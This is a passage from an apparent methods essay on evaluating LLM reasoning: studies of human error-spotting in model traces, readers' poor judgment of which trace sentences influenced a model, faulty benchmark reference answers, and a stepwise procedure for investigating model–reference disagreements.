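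People can be good at finding a faulty step when the trace is short. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted single errors in GPT-5's solutions, which averaged about four steps, and compared six ways of presenting them. With plain step-by-step traces, the 50 participants located 95.5% of the errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the sound traces. With the most popular format, in which the model states a plan and then carries it out, they located 57.1% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of the sound traces. This format was the favourite of 26% of participants. Each person saw each format only once in this task, so the difference in false alarms reflects only a few responses, but the difference in locating errors is large. The original answers were all correct, so the experiment doesn't test whether a trace helps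 people spot a wrong answer.

Readers are much worse at working out how a model used its trace. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, deleted single sentences from traces for school arithmetic problems and recorded whether a later sentence changed. They asked 80 people which of four earlier sentences had influenced the later one. People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. On the 25 questions where at least half chose the same sentence, the most popular choice was right only 40% of the time. Agreement between readers is therefore weak evidence about what influenced a model.

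The test may be somewhat unfair to readers. In one example, the correct answer was the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting it changed how the model continued, but the arithmetic does not depend on it. A reader who looked for the facts behind the later sentence would have answered incorrectly despite understanding the argument.

### Investigating a disagreement

A model's rationale can differ from a human reference without either being wrong. If the two contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction alone doesn't show which.

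As models improve, the reference answer is more likely to be the wrong one when the two disagree. Suppose the reference answers to a test are wrong 5% of the time, and the model's errors are independent of them. If the model is wrong 20% of the time, only the reference is wrong in about a sixth of the disagreements. If the model's error rate falls to 2%, that share rises to about 70%. For hard material, 5% is not too high an estimate, since 16 of the 99 physics questions mentioned earlier had faulty reference answers.

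For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 undecided. Among the questions they didn't accept at first, 65.9% of the mathematics rationales and 70.3% of the chemistry ones were invalid, often because they left out information or had garbled notation. When the researchers corrected a question or its answer, models' accuracy on those items rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. Some rise was to be expected because the researchers used models' repeated attempts as part of the evidence for finding faults, though experts made the final decisions.

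Their procedure, together with the step checks by Ansari and Liza, suggests how to investigate a single disagreement. Suppose a model loses marks because it never states that the Harry Styles song is not from the 12th century. An evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Check that the question is clear and the reference answer is right, treating these as separate matters from the rationale.
2. Check whether the disputed reference step follows from the premises it cites. If it doesn't, try all the premises. If it follows only from the full set, the citation is incomplete and the model should still be expected to agree with the claim. In this case it doesn't follow at all, so the model was right to leave it out.
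3. Apply the same test to the model's own steps. A mistake in the reference doesn't make the model's reasoning valid.
4. If a solver produced the verdict, compare its formulas with the original sentences before blaming either writer.
5. Ask an expert who has seen neither rationale to work through the disputed point, and record that verdict before showing them the two arguments. Palta and colleagues' results suggest that the order matters.
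6. If competent people still disagree, record the case as undecided, as Zhai and colleagues did.

The evaluator should also check some cases in which the model and the reference agree, because the model can make the same mistake as the person who wrote the reference. An evaluator who investigates only disagreements will find reference errors that lowered the model's score but miss those that raised it.
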